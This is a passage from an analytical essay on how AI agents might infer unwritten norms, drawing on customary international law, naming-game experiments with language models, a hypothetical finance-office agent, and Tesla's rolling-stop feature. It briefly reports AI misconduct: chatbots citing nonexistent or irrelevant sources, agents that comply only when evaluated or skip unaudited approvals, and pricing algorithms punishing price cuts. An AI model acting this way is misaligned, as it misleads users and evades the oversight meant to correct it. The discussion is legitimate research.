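The second case is the naming game, which Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran with 24 copies of a language model. In each round, two copies are paired at random and each picks a name from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy can see its own last five rounds. It is told to collect as many points as it can, but it isn't told about a wider population.

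The agents still converge on one name. They can affect each other's scores, and the winning name varies between runs, although some names win more often than others. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the name is a norm, but they consider the third test only weakly satisfied.

Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the verdict can change with group size. They gave agents two words to choose from. For large populations, they replaced the language models with simpler simulated agents that chose words with the same probabilities. Larger populations were more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose that word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Above the threshold, the convention fails the third test and counts as social scaffolding.

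A simpler case shows how group size can have this effect. Suppose each agent independently prefers word A with probability 0.55, and the group adopts the majority's choice. A group of 25 will choose A about 69 percent of the time, so groups of that size will often differ. A group of 1,001 will choose A more than 99.9 percent of the time. In the naming game, the agents also influence each other, which can strengthen or reverse a preference, or create one where individual agents had none.

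| Case | Is there a regularity? | Does it depend on members' reactions? | Do runs differ? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to scripted answers | Yes | No | Not reached | Emulated regularity |
| Naming game, 24 agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakly | Norm |
| Naming game above the threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Social scaffolding |

The last verdict is odd if we want to know what happens to someone who deviates. An agent that uses the wrong word loses 50 points in a population of either size, and the five rounds it remembers may not show which kind of population it is in. The third test concerns how a regularity arose and how easily it could have been different. That matters for predicting a new group's conventions, but much less for a newcomer who has to get along with an existing group.

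It is also debatable whether the naming game involves a norm even in the small group. When two agents pick different names, both automatically lose points and neither criticizes the other, much like Lewis's diners. The game meets Anagnou and Salge's definition because each agent can affect the other's score, but Hart would require someone to treat the mismatch as a fault.

Pricing algorithms come closer to enforcement. In a market simulated by Calvano and colleagues (2020), learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and answered a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices. These programs weren't language models, and nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts, but the price war makes undercutting costly in a way that a mismatched name doesn't.

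Most experiments with language models give the agents an explicit goal. In the naming game they have to maximize points, so they unsurprisingly converge on whatever earns points. Anagnou and Salge point out that a company's purchasing agent may have instructions only to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so one can't predict from a table of payoffs which norms many such agents would develop.

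### Stating a norm and following it

A model may state a norm correctly and still break it, as several results from Wynn and colleagues suggest. The rule "Use the word 'true' exactly twice" is easy to state, but the newcomer followed it only about 5 percent of the time. Compliance averaged 17 percent for rules that set an exact count and 42 percent for rules that set only a minimum. Even with Gemma 4 31B, compliance with exact-count rules reached only 28 percent. Replacing "and" with "drendal" throughout a message was also hard, because a single slip breaks the rule.

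A low rate could mean that the module failed to state the rule correctly or that the message failed to follow it. Let *s* be the probability that a module states the rule correctly and *f* the probability that the message then follows it. If messages almost never follow the rule by accident, the observed rate is *s* × *f*. A rate of 28 percent could mean that a module states the rule correctly 90 percent of the time and the message then follows it 31 percent of the time, or the reverse. Giving the model the rule would measure *f* directly, which would be easy because many of the 48 rules come from an existing test of instruction-following.

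Asking the models to reason more about other agents' beliefs hardly helped. On six of the rules, Qwen3 8B with the Theory of Mind module followed the rule 20.0 percent of the time. This rose to 21.1 percent with added estimates of what each member thought about the newcomer, 20.9 percent with confidence scores instead, and 20.5 percent with both. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between rules, and each rule had only one run.

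A model may also state a norm correctly only after breaking it, which is too late to be useful. Anagnou and Salge warn that models may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then carry on as before, so they measure regularities in what agents do, not in what agents say about it. One could test an apology by making the sanctions harsher. If the apologies change but the behavior doesn't, the sanctions aren't affecting anything that controls the behavior.

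## What can the lawyers' method offer AI systems, and where does the comparison fail?

Suppose an AI agent takes over clerical work in a company's finance office. It can read years of email and payment records, but nobody has told it which of the office's routines are rules. Over the past year, all 52 weekly sales reports went out on a Friday and all 600 payments had two approvals. One Wednesday, a manager asks it to send this week's report at once because she is about to board a plane, and to pay an overdue $3,000 invoice although the second approver is on leave. Most people who have worked in an office would send the report but hesitate over the payment, even though neither pattern has had an exception.

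### Turning the tests into procedures

A programmer could rewrite the tests for custom as steps for such an agent. AI researchers have arrived at some of these steps independently. The rest are inferences from rules that the International Law Commission wrote for judges and government lawyers, not for software. The last column of the table shows which steps come from AI research and which are inferences.

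| Legal test | What the agent would do | Data it needs | Where the link to AI comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish practice and acceptance separately | Store how often people do something apart from any evidence that they must | Records of conduct, plus complaints, requests and excuses | Olson and Forbus's program already stores the two separately |
| List rival motives | Look for cases where another motive would produce different behavior | Deadlines, work schedules, software settings | Inference, though Scobee and Sastry's comparison with an empty floor is similar |
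| Weigh reactions to deviation | Ask whether people would have objected if the departure had not been there | Departures and near-departures, with what followed | Wynn and colleagues suggest this check |
| Count silence only from those who knew and could object | Ignore silence unless the records show both, and a reason to object | Who saw the departure, who was responsible, who could safely complain | Inference |
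| Prefer conduct that no written instruction explains | Set aside acts that a policy or program required | Policies, contracts and software rules, with their limits | Inference |
| Record objectors | Note who rejects the standard, since when and for which cases | Dated objections and the replies | Inference |

The Friday pattern in the office has other obvious explanations. The sales figures close on Thursday night, and the clerk who used to send the report worked only at the end of the week. Either fact would explain 52 Friday reports even if nobody cared about the day.

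The agent finds a written policy that requires two approvals for payments above $5,000, and the accounting program enforces it. The agent has to obey the policy, but the policy doesn't cover a $3,000 invoice. The payments above $5,000 show only that the program works, so the useful evidence of an unwritten norm is the 220 smaller payments that also had two approvals. Lawyers similarly look to the conduct of states outside a treaty for evidence of a custom. Even the smaller payments might reflect convenience, since the approvers may click through every payment in one batch.

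Nobody departed from either pattern during the year, so the agent has to look for people who came close. In March a clerk warned that the report might slip to Monday, and her manager answered "no rush". In May a buyer asked to release $2,000 with one approval because a supplier had stopped deliveries. The head of finance refused, even though this did the company some harm, and the buyer apologized for asking. As with the Portuguese troops in India, the request suggests that someone had the power to refuse it.

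Suppose the agent starts by giving each pattern a 20 percent chance of being binding. If a refusal like the one in May happens 70 percent of the time under a norm and 5 percent of the time under a habit, the probability that the payment pattern is binding rises to about 78 percent. If "no rush" is the answer 5 percent of the time under a norm and 60 percent under a habit, the probability that the Friday pattern is binding falls to about 2 percent. These rates are invented, but two short email exchanges distinguished patterns that 652 instances of conduct could not.

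Silence is harder to use as evidence. Suppose the agent goes back another year and finds four small payments with only one approval and no complaint. These payments are evidence against a norm only if the head of finance opened the entries. If the single approver was the owner of the company, a junior clerk's silence means little either way. To check this, the agent would need access logs and some idea of who is afraid of whom. Collecting that information amounts to close surveillance of the staff, so a company could reasonably prefer an agent that has less information and asks more questions.

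The treatment of objectors has to change in an office. Suppose warehouse staff have said from the start that they won't wait for a second signature on delivery charges. Unlike persistent objectors among states, employees can't normally exempt themselves from a rule by complaining about it. Their objection is still worth recording, because it suggests that a rule exists and that its application to delivery charges is in dispute.

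### When should the agent ask?

A judge can't telephone 190 governments, but an office agent can usually ask someone. Let *p* be the probability that a pattern is binding, *F* the cost of following it when it isn't, *V* the cost of violating it when it is, and *A* the cost of interrupting someone to ask. If the answer is reliable, asking is the best choice when it costs less than both alternatives:

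*A* < (1 − *p*)*F* and *A* < *pV*

which is the same as

*A*/*V* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*F*

The table applies this to the two requests, with made-up costs. Following the pattern means holding the report until Friday or the payment until the second approver returns.

| | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a norm, *p* | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Cost if needlessly followed, *F* | 20 | 30 |
| Cost if violated, *V* | 2 | 1,000 |
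| Expected cost of following | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| Expected cost of departing | 0.04 | 780 |
| Cost of asking, *A* | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | Send it now | Ask |

With these costs, the agent should ask about the payment when *p* is between 0.001 and about 0.97, but about the report only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95. The agent should have asked about the payment even without the May email, so the evidence about norms matters less than one might expect.

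It also matters whom the agent asks. The manager who wants the invoice paid may say "go ahead" without knowing the rule. If she wrongly says this 5 percent of the time when there is a rule, asking her has an expected loss of 1 + 0.78 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40, far more than the 6.6 from waiting. Asking is better than waiting only if the person asked makes this mistake less than about 0.7 percent of the time. In the law of immunity, a minister's state can waive the immunity but the minister can't. By analogy, permission to skip the second approval should come from whoever is responsible for that safeguard, probably the head of finance. But an agent that asks her fifty times a day will get hasty answers, so both the burden of asking and the error rate would rise.

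An AI agent can seldom use experiments instead of asking whether a norm is binding. A newcomer could safely have tested its guesses in the debates that Wynn and colleagues set up, but an agent handling real payments could not safely skip a safeguard to see whether anyone objects.

### Judges have advantages that an agent lacks

Governments employ people to put their legal positions in writing, and a diplomatic protest normally names the offence. Office workers often don't explain what they do, and those who disapprove may not say why. Wynn and colleagues point out that people commonly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove posts without explanation. Suppose an AI agent sends a late report with a joke in it to the wrong mailing list, and a colleague stops answering its messages. The agent can't tell from the silence alone whether the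 colleague objected to the lateness, the joke or the choice of mailing list.

A court also hears from two sides that have each spent months looking for evidence against the other. An agent that decides alone has no opponent to produce an email it overlooked. A company could have a second model argue the opposite case, but if both search the same incomplete records, both will miss the evidence those records lack.

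Courts rule after hearing arguments, usually about something a state has already done, while the agent has to act before anyone rules. A court that finds the evidence too weak can rule against the side that had to prove the rule, which in the *Lotus* case left Turkey free to prosecute. A similar presumption of freedom would suit the Friday report but would be reckless for payments, so an agent needs different defaults for different actions.

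There is also no agreed legal method to copy. The International Court of Justice often asserts a custom without showing how it found it, and lawyers disagree about whether very consistent practice can make up for weak evidence of belief. On a simple sliding scale, 600 approvals out of 600 would be enough by themselves, but so would 52 Fridays out of 52. Programmers can test each version of the method on simulated groups whose norms they know and count how often it gets the right answer. Lawyers can't do this because nobody has a set of known correct answers for customary international law.

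### Rolling through stop signs

A machine can reproduce common conduct that is against the law even when its designers know the law. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to the limited group of drivers who were testing its driver-assistance software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, gives seven conditions under which a car could pass a stop sign without stopping:

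1. Someone had enabled the feature in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an intersection where all traffic had to stop.
3. It was moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. It had a sufficient view of the intersection.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

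After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and said it would disable the feature through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature.

Tesla's engineers wrote the feature deliberately, so it is not an example of a learning system mistaking a habit for a norm. The company's later software is closer to one. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk on a neural network that learned from videos of Tesla customers driving. Human graders assessed the videos, and Tesla trained the network only on those that showed what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Selecting videos by human judgment rather than by how common the behavior is is an improvement, but a passenger in a hurry may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through a stop sign.

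In an August 2023 demonstration, a car running the new software slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted marking without stopping. InsideEVs reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy cited company data showing that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. If the 0.5 percent figure is right, a thousand unfiltered videos of stop signs would contain about five full stops, and each would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the two kinds to count equally. The car probably failed to stop because it was imitating human drivers, though a single demonstration can't prove it.

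The legal tests help because they don't treat frequent violations as permission. A driver ticketed for rolling through a stop sign is more likely to claim that she did stop, or that a branch hid the sign, than to claim a general right to roll through. As in Nicaragua's case, such excuses support the rule. But other drivers may honk at someone who stops completely when there is no cross traffic, so drivers and the police can react in opposite ways. Someone has to decide whose reactions count before an algorithm can weigh them. The traffic code settles this for stop signs, and a carmaker can look up the rule without inferring it.

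In 2023, American regulators were studying whether self-driving cars may imitate human habits that blur traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs, according to Teslarati. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that on October 9, 2026 the regulator began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the file lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. These are allegations, and the file contains no evidence that the cars learned to speed from people. School zones would be difficult for a system that did copy traffic, because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours, and most of the cars it had recorded on the same street could have been driving faster legally.

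### When copies enter the record

An agent that copies a pattern also adds to it. Suppose the staff of an office send 80 percent of their reports on Fridays out of habit. An agent takes over 60 percent of the reports and sends all of them on Fridays. The next record will show

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 100% = 92%

If the staff then drift toward the usual day, the record after that will show about 97 percent of reports sent on that day. Each round multiplies the share sent on other days by 0.4. A later agent that reads these records will see growing support for a rule that nobody has adopted.

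One remedy is to label the agent's own actions and leave them out of the count, much as the judges in the North Sea case set aside the conduct of treaty parties. Both approaches leave little evidence when most of the conduct is excluded. Once agents send 95 percent of the reports, little human conduct remains to study, and the people who still send reports may be copying the agents. The same behavior at a hundred companies also shouldn't count as a hundred independent instances if it comes from copies of one model.

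Custom among states forms through this kind of feedback. Other governments copied Truman's claim to the continental shelf until it became law. But those governments were claiming rights and accepting duties for themselves, and others could protest. The Commission doesn't count the beliefs of companies or charities toward custom, and an office has a similar reason not to let its software help decide the office's norms. The software can still start a norm by accident. If colleagues start planning around Friday reports and scolding anyone who sends one on Monday, the norm is real even though an agent's habit created it.

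### Asking chatbots what custom is

International law could develop a similar loop if lawyers come to rely on chatbots to tell them what custom requires. In 2025, international lawyers asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about custom, compared the answers with their own knowledge of the law, and then asked the chatbots for evidence.

The chatbots did well on established questions. ChatGPT defined custom correctly and distinguished a sense of legal obligation from habit and courtesy. It affirmed the ban on torture and explained why secret violations by some governments don't undo it. Both chatbots answered that custom does not prohibit the death penalty. When the lawyers challenged ChatGPT to treat countries that still use the death penalty as persistent objectors, it declined, because widespread disagreement differs from a few states' objections to an accepted rule. Both chatbots also rejected a supposed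 right to a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles.

The chatbots did much worse with sources. ChatGPT listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea. The sources it offered showed only that Australia supported a twelve-mile limit for itself, and when the lawyers pressed, it conceded that it had no evidence of an objection. This error is serious because lawyers put so much weight on protests. When the lawyers asked for sources on how countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America viewed a rule of state responsibility, ChatGPT gave one link for all three regions, to a report on the rights of gay and transgender people in Africa. Meta AI cited a nonexistent opinion of the International Court of Justice on the death penalty.

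Another mistake involved real cases. As evidence that China's highest court upholds the ban on torture, ChatGPT cited two decisions that overturned convictions based on tortured confessions. The lawyers found that the court may have acted mainly because someone else had confessed to the crimes. ChatGPT's answer cited official conduct that fitted the rule but did not account for this other possible motive.

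When the lawyers asked ChatGPT about its method, it described the standard search for practice and *opinio juris*. In a separate conversation, it said that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training data and does not evaluate the evidence independently. A chatbot's account of its method is therefore poor evidence that it followed that method. Scholars make a similar complaint about the International Court of Justice.

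The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in this experiment and may no longer make the same errors, but some of the lawyers' concerns would remain. They suspected, without the data to prove it, that training data contain more writing by scholars and advocacy groups than by governments, whose views are the ones that count for custom. They also feared that people would start to treat a chatbot's answers as the law, which would give governments a reason to flood the internet with statements of the rules they want. More accurate chatbots could make this worse, since people check a source less often once it has usually been right.

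### Should norms replace preferences?

The finance agent uses norms to decide how to carry out a request. Some researchers would go further and make norms the main target of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences of its user or of humanity as a whole. On this view, the finance agent should do what a good payments clerk would do, which may not be to pay at once as the manager wants.

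They argue that preferences make a poor target because they change over time, don't rank some options against each other, and can be objectionable. Adding up everyone's preferences also requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's losses. They point out that companies already train models partly on norms. The people who grade a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it.

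One objection is that people won't agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, persuasively, that agreeing on some constraints is easier than ranking every possible outcome, and that different groups can use different systems where a system hardly affects outsiders. They also suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, which is riskier because nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement. A designer who relies on one has no safeguard against wishful thinking comparable to the Commission's requirement of practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive, so an agent needs some other basis for refusing to follow a bad one.

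Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, start from the problem that nobody can write instructions for every situation, and that laws and norms also have gaps. They want agents to have normative competence, defined as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behavior caused them, and adjust. International law is one of their examples of an order whose members enforce the rules without a central authority. They also want agents to know where to look for authoritative answers and when to consult them. They acknowledge that even a competent agent cannot avoid some violations if it can learn a rule only by breaking it.

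Competence alone would not make the finance agent trustworthy. If it learned that nobody audits payments under $500, it could skip the second approval on those without being sanctioned. Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, normative compliance, based on how many more sanctionable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's norms. An agent that skipped ten required approvals unnoticed would avoid every sanction but have ten violations by this measure. Hart made a similar distinction when he denied that a rule is only a prediction of punishment.

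Training an agent to comply in this sense may be difficult. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that scoring an agent's behavior teaches it to comply when someone is evaluating it, and that penalizing the violations evaluators catch favors agents that are good at not getting caught. It proposes building systems in which the clearly forbidden options are unavailable, and relying on an agent's dispositions and on human oversight only for the vaguer cases. The accounting program that won't release more than $5,000 on one approval already works this way. But someone has to know a rule before building it in, so this doesn't help with the unwritten norm about smaller payments.

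Hadfield and colleagues propose "model specification institutions" to make norms easier for agents to find. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a standard, give examples of behavior that meets it, and answer agents' questions as they come up. A retailers' association, for instance, could commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. Large numbers of agents could then ask what a norm requires instead of inferring it. But these institutions would face the same difficulty as the Commission does with its draft articles, since a written standard may record what a group already accepts or propose something new. If millions of agents applied a new standard at once, it could become the practice before anyone had time to object.

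Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. They argue that people would otherwise have less reason to obey the law as agents replaced human business partners. But mistaking a habit for a norm does more harm when agents enforce it. One agent that wrongly avoids sending reports on Mondays causes a few delays, but thousands of agents that shun anyone who sends a Monday report have imposed a new rule. Enforcing a real norm too rigidly also does harm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also calls for normatively competent agents, gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a rule against slurs by banning minority users who have reclaimed the words.

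*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that better institutions could make agents more effective without improving their aims. The pricing algorithms that answered each price cut with a price war enforced a regularity effectively, and their customers paid higher prices as a result.
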